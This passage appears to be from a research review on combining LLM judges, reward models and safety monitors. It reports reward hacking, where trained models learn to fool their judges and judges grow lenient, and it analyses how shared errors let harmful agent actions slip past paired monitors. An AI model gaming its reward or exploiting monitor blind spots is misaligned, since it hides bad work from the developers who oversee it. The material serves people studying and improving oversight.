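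The gains came even though the judges made very similar errors, with an average correlation of 0.78 in the ten original cases. By Kish's formula, six equally good judges with that correlation are worth only 1.23 independent ones. Mistakes in the human scores may account for some of the correlation. Requiring different model families did not solve the problem, since a panel of three judges from three families did worse than a panel of three that included two versions of Gemma.

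In one translation test, JudgeMoE had a correlation of only 0.04 with human scores, while the best judge reached 0.14. Retraining JudgeMoE on two judges raised its correlation to 0.16. The original network had already given the weakest judge almost no weight, so removing the unhelpful judges and retraining worked better than learning a small weight for a judge.

In another translation test, the case for following one source was even clearer. COMET, a specialised measure of translation quality, had a correlation of 0.433 on its own, while a panel of three language models reached 0.247. When Liu and colleagues added COMET to that panel, JudgeMoE's correlation fell to 0.162. A flexible weighting system can in principle learn to follow its best member, but training does not guarantee this. Comparing the options on separate labelled items correctly identified COMET alone as the best choice.

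### Pairwise comparisons and shared errors

For judges that only pick the better of two answers, the usual way to produce a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a strength and makes the chance of preferring one answer depend on the difference between their strengths. Two models from early 2026 add a reliability term for each judge, one by Xu, Tan and colleagues and the other in *Who can we trust?*. In the latter, the chance that judge k prefers answer i to answer j is

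P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ)

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the strengths of the answers. A small σₖ means that even a slight difference in quality strongly affects the judge's preference. The model learns the strengths and the judges' σ values together, without labels. *Who can we trust?* reports that it consistently beats averaging, and that the σ values closely match how often each judge contradicts itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Consistency is only a partial sign of reliability, however. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself in this way.

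Ahn tested a model of this kind on the 100 random panels, using comparisons derived from the judges' ratings. The reliability term improved the ranking in five of six tests, by 0.001 to 0.015. In the sixth, which used all the WMT22 items, it lowered the correlation from 0.359 to 0.349.

These models still assume that judges err independently once the quality of the answers is known. CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues that Ahn also tested, allows for shared influences. It separates links between particular judges from rating patterns that a few common factors can explain, which might include quality and length. With every item available, CARE beat the plain average on all three benchmarks, by 0.003 to 0.016. With 50 items, it tied with the average on one benchmark and lost on the other two, as expected of a method that has more relationships to estimate.

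Balasubramanian and colleagues instead use an Ising model, which has a term for each pair of judges (36 pairs for nine judges) to capture their tendency to vote together. If this tendency is equally strong for good and bad answers, the ideal rule is still a weighted vote. But if two judges tend to pass the same bad answers, the ideal rule also depends on whether they agree on the item, because a pass from both is weaker evidence than their separate records suggest.

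### Why the experiments disagree

The studies differ in what they combined, how they set the weights and which single judge they used for comparison.

| Experiment | What the panel combined | How it set the weights | How researchers chose the single judge | Weighted panel against that judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA | Ratings | Agreement, no labels | Agreement with the panel | Won on all three benchmarks |
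| Weaver | Pass/fail verdicts | Agreement and a few labels | Results on the test | Won on two of three benchmarks |
| Layout programs | Pass/fail verdicts | Agreement and about ten labels | The same ten labels | Won on average in both domains |
| Layout judges | Pass/fail verdicts | Agreement and about ten labels | The same ten labels | Lost all four comparisons |
| JudgeMoE | Probabilities for each score | Human labels | Results on the test | Won in 12 of 16 cases |
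| Kohli's nine judges | Votes | Accuracy, error correlation or agreement | Results on the test | Mostly lost |

Votes discard information that scores and probabilities preserve. Liu and colleagues measured this loss by giving the same network different amounts of information from the same judges. The network's average correlation with human ratings was 0.263 when it received only each judge's chosen score, and 0.378 when it also received the expected score and measures of uncertainty. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues fitted logistic regression with plenty of labels, keeping the verifiers' full scores instead of converting them to pass or fail improved selection by 3 to 5 points on the benchmarks in the Weaver table.

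Rank correlation may also favour panels. A single judge using a five-point scale can only sort 1,600 summaries into five groups, while averaging five judges' scores can break many of the ties. This helps if a developer needs a ranking, but it matters less for a decision to accept or reject. A finer scale might give a single judge some of the same advantage.

Equal weighting does worse when judges differ widely in reliability, but whether it is better to weight by reliability or use only the best judge depends on how many good judges there are. In Ahn's example, the judges had reliabilities from 0.4 to 0.8, and even a plain average beat the best judge. If instead one judge has a reliability of 0.8 and the other four have 0.4, the best judge's accuracy is still 0.64, but a plain average reaches only 0.61. Perfect weights reach 0.72 if the errors are independent. If the weaker judges mostly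 make the same mistakes, much of that advantage over the best judge disappears, and following the best judge becomes a sensible choice.

Labels help only if there are enough of them for the rule being used. Five labelled problems were too few to set 33 separate weights, and ten labelled layouts were too few to reliably identify the best of 50 programs. AGORA and Weaver avoid this problem by learning from unlabelled items, which are easier to get, but they depend on agreement among judges being a sign of accuracy.

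Whether weighting wins can depend on which single judge it is compared with. On MATH500, Weaver beats the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench by 15 points but loses by one point to the model that did best on the test itself. The first comparison is the relevant one for a developer who has no labels for the task. If there are enough labels to find the best judge, the second is more relevant, though it still favors the single judge, which was chosen using the test results.

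Finally, a weighting rule must be able to ignore a bad judge. Kohli's accuracy-based weights could not do this. AGORA's weights fall almost to zero for random judges, and Weaver removes some verifiers completely. JudgeMoE's translation results show that this ability is not enough, because training may not produce weights that use it well. A developer with spare labels can test the weighted panel, smaller panels and each judge alone on items not used to set the weights. Liu and colleagues chose among such options this way in eight cases and got an average correlation of 0.373, compared with 0.379 when they used the test results to pick the best option each time.

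## Judges used to train models and to monitor them

Benchmark comparisons use a fixed set of answers in which good and bad ones are usually both common. In training, the model's answers change in response to the judge. In monitoring, bad behaviour may be so rare that nearly every alarm is false. Training and monitoring also last long enough that a judge's reliability can change after the developer has measured it.

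### How training makes a judge less reliable

Suppose a model writes 100 equally good answers to a question, and a judge with a typical error of 10 points picks the one it scores highest. That answer's score is about 25 points too high on average, because the judge picks the answer with the largest error in its favor. Averaging the scores of nine such judges reduces the overstatement to about 8 points if their errors are independent, but only to about 19 if every pair of judges has an error correlation of 0.5. With 10,000 answers, these three figures rise to 39, 13 and 29. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general limit on this overstatement. The limit grows with the size of the combined error and, very slowly, with the number of answers.

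Training is a similar search, but it also changes the model, so later answers contain more of whatever fooled the judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model answer school mathematics problems without reasoning first, which limited its accuracy to about 20%. The model then judged its own answers, and training favoured those it accepted. Its accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. These figures imply that the proportion of correct verdicts fell from 48% to 27%, and that by the end an accepted answer was hardly more likely to be right than one picked at random.

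When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the known solution instead of using the judge's verdicts, the judge did not become more lenient, so training against those verdicts caused the leniency. The damage was much smaller when the model could reason before answering, because it then made fewer mistakes that training could teach it to disguise.

### The mean, the lowest score or a single model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether several reward models would resist overoptimisation better than one. A large reward model stood in for human raters. The researchers used its preferences to train five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the preferences to imitate human disagreement. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models and used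 the large one to check whether the language model's answers had really improved.

They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If three judges score an answer 8, 8 and 2, the mean is 6 and the lowest score is 2. The variance is 8, so subtracting a quarter of it from the mean gives 4.

When the reward models picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, all three rules improved the final result by up to about 30% over a single model, and by up to about 75% with flipped preferences. But with flipped preferences, the mean eventually began to pick worse answers as the search widened, while the two more cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for straying from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final answers noticeably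 worse. (The single-model results are averages over the five members, not results for the best one.)

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. For each task and model size, they pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, making 25 reward models. The largest ones had similar accuracy on held-out preferences about summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs usually disagreed about which of 16 summaries was best. Models that perform similarly on a calibration set can therefore reward different things.

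A larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with the original model's output. On average, it rated the summaries chosen by a single reward model higher 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for five reward models from the same pretraining run and 90% for five from different runs. Averaging the scores was usually the best way to combine them or close to it, and using the lowest score was worse overall.

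Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers all three rules:

combined score = −β ln(average of e^(−score/β))

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. For scores of 8, 8 and 2, a β of 2 gives 4.0. If uncertainty about the true score follows a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. That version can be too cautious. In the example, subtracting the full variance from the mean gives −2, which is lower than any judge's score. The choice of β reflects how badly wrong the judges might be but does not use their past records, so these rules guard against exploitation without weighting the judges by reliability.

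Later experiments compare panels with named single judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, using judges to score its answers against lists of criteria. The table shows how well the trained model did on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
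| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Mean of Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.307 |
| The same, ignoring answers they disagree on | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, ignoring answers they disagree on | 0.364 |

The unweighted average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores did worse than DeepSeek's scores alone. Confidence weighting, which gives more weight to a judge that puts most of its probability on one score, also did worse than the best single judge when used on its own. Combining the judges worked better than using the best one only when training ignored answers on which their scores differed by more than 30% of the scale.

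That lead may be partly luck. The reported uncertainty covers differences between test questions but not between training runs. When Liu and colleagues tried disagreement limits of 25%, 30% and 35% with Gemini and DeepSeek, the scores on a sample of the test questions were 0.301, 0.330 and 0.273. Such large changes from small adjustments suggest that scores vary a lot between runs, and choosing the limit by its score on test questions favours a lucky run. On science questions, where they trained each method five times, the best panel scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which is not a significant difference.

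Afrin and Shihab compared the rules without training anything. A weak model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and five judges helped to pick one answer per problem. Picking by the mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, by the lowest score for 13, by weights based on the judges' shared errors for 13, and by a single judge chosen using other problems for 9. Chance could explain these differences, but the single judge clearly overstated the quality of its picks more than the mean did.

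*Rationale Matters* (2026) used other models' assessments to train a reward model for images and text. Using the average of several judges' assessments as the reward gave substantially worse results than using only the best judge's.

### When every judge has the same flaw

None of these rules can detect a mistake that all the judges make. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, the reward models for a helpful assistant all scored answers with lists higher. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data contained a list, but after training against the whole ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the reward models judged overall quality, and became short and vague when the reward models judged factual accuracy.

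*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, training against it approaches training against the true reward, provided the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share an error, adding more of them does not stop the model from exploiting it. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal such an error.

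Zhou tested a strict panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which accepted an answer only if all three did, the pass-or-fail version of taking the lowest score. After the model had trained with only its own verdicts as the reward, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 44% to 65%, so errors that got past one judge often got past the others. When the panel provided the reward, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and that of a larger judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

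After training, the panel still accepted fewer wrong answers than the single judge did, but it also rejected more right ones. Each, when used as the reward, ended up only about 6 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

Averaging more judges does not solve this either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) used the average of four models' verdicts as the reward. This reward rose more smoothly than a single model's, but in long training runs accuracy still collapsed while the reward kept rising. In runs with a single judge, giving it the correct answers to 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse.

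Changing what a judge does can help more than adding judges. When Zhou made the judge write down its own solution before comparing it with the model's answer, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the solution without having to commit to it first. Writing the solution first works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, this method made the smallest judge worse.

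### Two monitors and a rare event

Suppose one in every 1,000 actions by a deployed AI agent is harmful. Monitor A catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Monitor B catches 70% and raises a false alarm on 5%. If their errors are independent, 100,000 actions divide as follows.

| Monitors' verdicts | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Chance the action is harmful |
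|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarm | 63 | 50 | 56% |
| Only A alarms | 27 | 949 | 2.8% |
| Only B alarms | 7 | 4,945 | 0.14% |
| Neither alarms | 3 | 93,956 | 0.003% |

A developer who uses only A gets 1,089 alarms, of which 90 (8.3%) are real. B's verdicts split these alarms into a small group in which more than half are real and a large group in which few are. If people have time to check 100 actions, they will find about eight harmful ones by picking at random from all of A's alarms, and about 56 by picking from the alarms that B also flags.

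The odds start at 1 to 999. Because the verdicts are independent, each one multiplies the odds by its own factor, which is 90 for an alarm from A, 14 for an alarm from B, and 0.32 for no alarm from B.

Overall accuracy would be a poor basis for choosing a monitor here. A is right on 99.0% of actions and B on 95.0%, but a monitor that never raises an alarm is right on 99.9% and catches nothing. For rare events, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate have to be measured separately.

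A developer can also combine the alarms into a single rule.

| Rule | Harmful actions caught, out of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90 | 999 |
| Either alarms | 97 | 5,944 |
| Both alarm | 63 | 50 |

Compared with A alone, the "either" rule catches seven more harmful actions but requires 4,952 more checks, or about 700 per catch. The alarms that only A raises take about 36 checks per catch. So a developer willing to make up to 100 checks to catch one harmful action should check all of A's alarms, starting with those B confirms, and ignore those that only B raises. The "both" rule suits a developer who can check very little, or whose system blocks actions automatically and must rarely block a harmless one.

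If A gives a score instead of a bare alarm, the developer could simply raise its threshold. Signal detection theory usually assumes that a monitor's scores follow one bell curve for harmful actions and another, equally wide, for harmless ones. On that assumption, a stricter A alone would catch about 63 harmful actions with 50 false alarms, the same as requiring both monitors to alarm. Combining the two monitors' scores with ideal weights would catch about 79 with 34 false alarms. The second monitor is therefore most useful when the developer keeps its scores. (These figures depend on the far tails of the curves, where real scores may not follow the assumption.)

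### What shared errors do to the alarms

The 56% figure depends heavily on the monitors being independent. If they are, B would repeat only 5% of A's false alarms. But if unusual wording or a rare but legitimate command triggers both monitors, B will repeat more of them. The next table keeps each monitor's overall rates the same and their catches independent.

| Share of A's false alarms that B repeats | Chance of harm if both alarm | Chance of harm if only A alarms |
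|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 56% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 24% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 11% | 5.1% |
| 70% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

When B confirms 70% of A's false alarms, it confirms them as often as A's real alarms, so B's verdict adds nothing. The correlation between their false alarms is 0.30 in that case and only 0.07 in the second row. When false alarms are this rare, a seemingly negligible correlation can remove most of the benefit of a second monitor.

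Shared false alarms mainly damage the "both" rule, while shared misses damage the "either" rule, which is useful only if B catches some of the ten harmful actions that A misses. If they miss the same actions, the rule may catch only 90, no more than A alone, and still produce thousands of extra false alarms. Zhou found shared misses even before any model was trained against a judge. Three judges from two model families unanimously accepted 16.4% of incorrect programs, about 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were independent.

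### How quickly reliability drifts

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed two judges through training. One judge provided the reward, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the model's answers every 25 steps. The researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met but all three outside judges rejected.

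With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the outside panel on 83% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. These agreement rates ranked the judges correctly but barely indicated how much their reliability would differ during training. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

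A problem remained even with the stronger judge. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges asked only which answer was better preferred the original. The criteria rewarded completeness and left out other qualities, so any judge following them would share this flaw.

The measured effect of training also depends on which judge checks it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training lowered a model's score on criteria written by doctors by 8.2 points when the grader was a judge from the same family as the training judge, and by 28.1 points when it was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from another family. The share of criteria that the first judge passed and DeepSeek failed rose from 27.5% before training to between 44% and 46% after.

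Judges that reason before scoring may be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with non-reasoning judges learned to exploit them, while those trained with reasoning judges kept improving according to a stronger judge. Much of that improvement came suddenly after 700 to 1,000 training steps. It could reflect a real gain or a strategy that exploited the stronger judge too.

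No fixed interval for recalibration suits every system. Mahmoud and colleagues checked every 25 training steps, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) every 20, using a stronger judge from another family. A developer should also recalibrate whenever the judge, its instructions, the model it judges or the task changes. If a judge was right 90% of the time, about 70 fresh labelled items give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 80% accuracy. Detecting a fall to 85% with the same probability takes about 250 items.

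Those items must come from the current model, because the original calibration set can show that the judge has changed but not that the model has learned to produce answers the judge gets wrong.

Labels are harder to get for a monitor of rare events. A random sample of 70,000 actions would contain only about 70 harmful ones, so developers have to test catch rates partly on invented examples, which may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. False alarms are easier to track. Nearly all of A's alarms are false, so a rise in its false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would almost double the number of alarms, and the developer would notice without any labels. The rise would also cut the chance that an alarm is real from 8.3% to 4.3%. A fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80% would reduce that chance only to 7.4%, but it could go unnoticed because it would hardly change the number of alarms.

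Measuring a judge's errors does not guarantee a way to fix them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six attempts to make a code-quality judge match expert ratings of 54 software repositories. Stricter definitions and added checks failed. Making the judge give its reasons before its score raised exact agreement by 9.3 percentage points, to 52%. That gain is only five repositories, and with six attempts on the same 54, one could have raised agreement by chance, so the result needs testing on new repositories.

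### What extra judges cost

In training, a judge scores every answer the model produces. Liu and colleagues generated eight answers per prompt, so a second judge required eight more judgments. They note that earlier work using lists of criteria as rewards usually relied on one judge and treated the choice as a technical detail. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, developers often choose weak judges for this kind of training partly because of cost. They use one judge during training and a panel of three expensive judges only for periodic checks on 300 test prompts.

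*AgentTune* recommends a similar division. The toolkit is designed to use its large AI judge mainly for evaluation reports, because calling it for every answer during training would cause long delays for a small improvement in the reward. For training, it offers a small text classifier instead. It also has a fixed rule that caps the judge's score when an answer shares no words with the documents it should be using. This rule takes almost no compute and does not depend on another language model.

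Several reward models can also share most of their computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three scoring layers to one model and got results similar to using three separate models. However, the scoring layers all depend on the same underlying model and may inherit its mistakes.

For monitors, the number of actions B has to examine depends on the rule. If B only helps to decide which of A's alarms people should check first, it has to examine 1,089 of the 100,000 actions. Under the "either" rule, it has to examine every action on which A raises no alarm, which is nearly 99,000.
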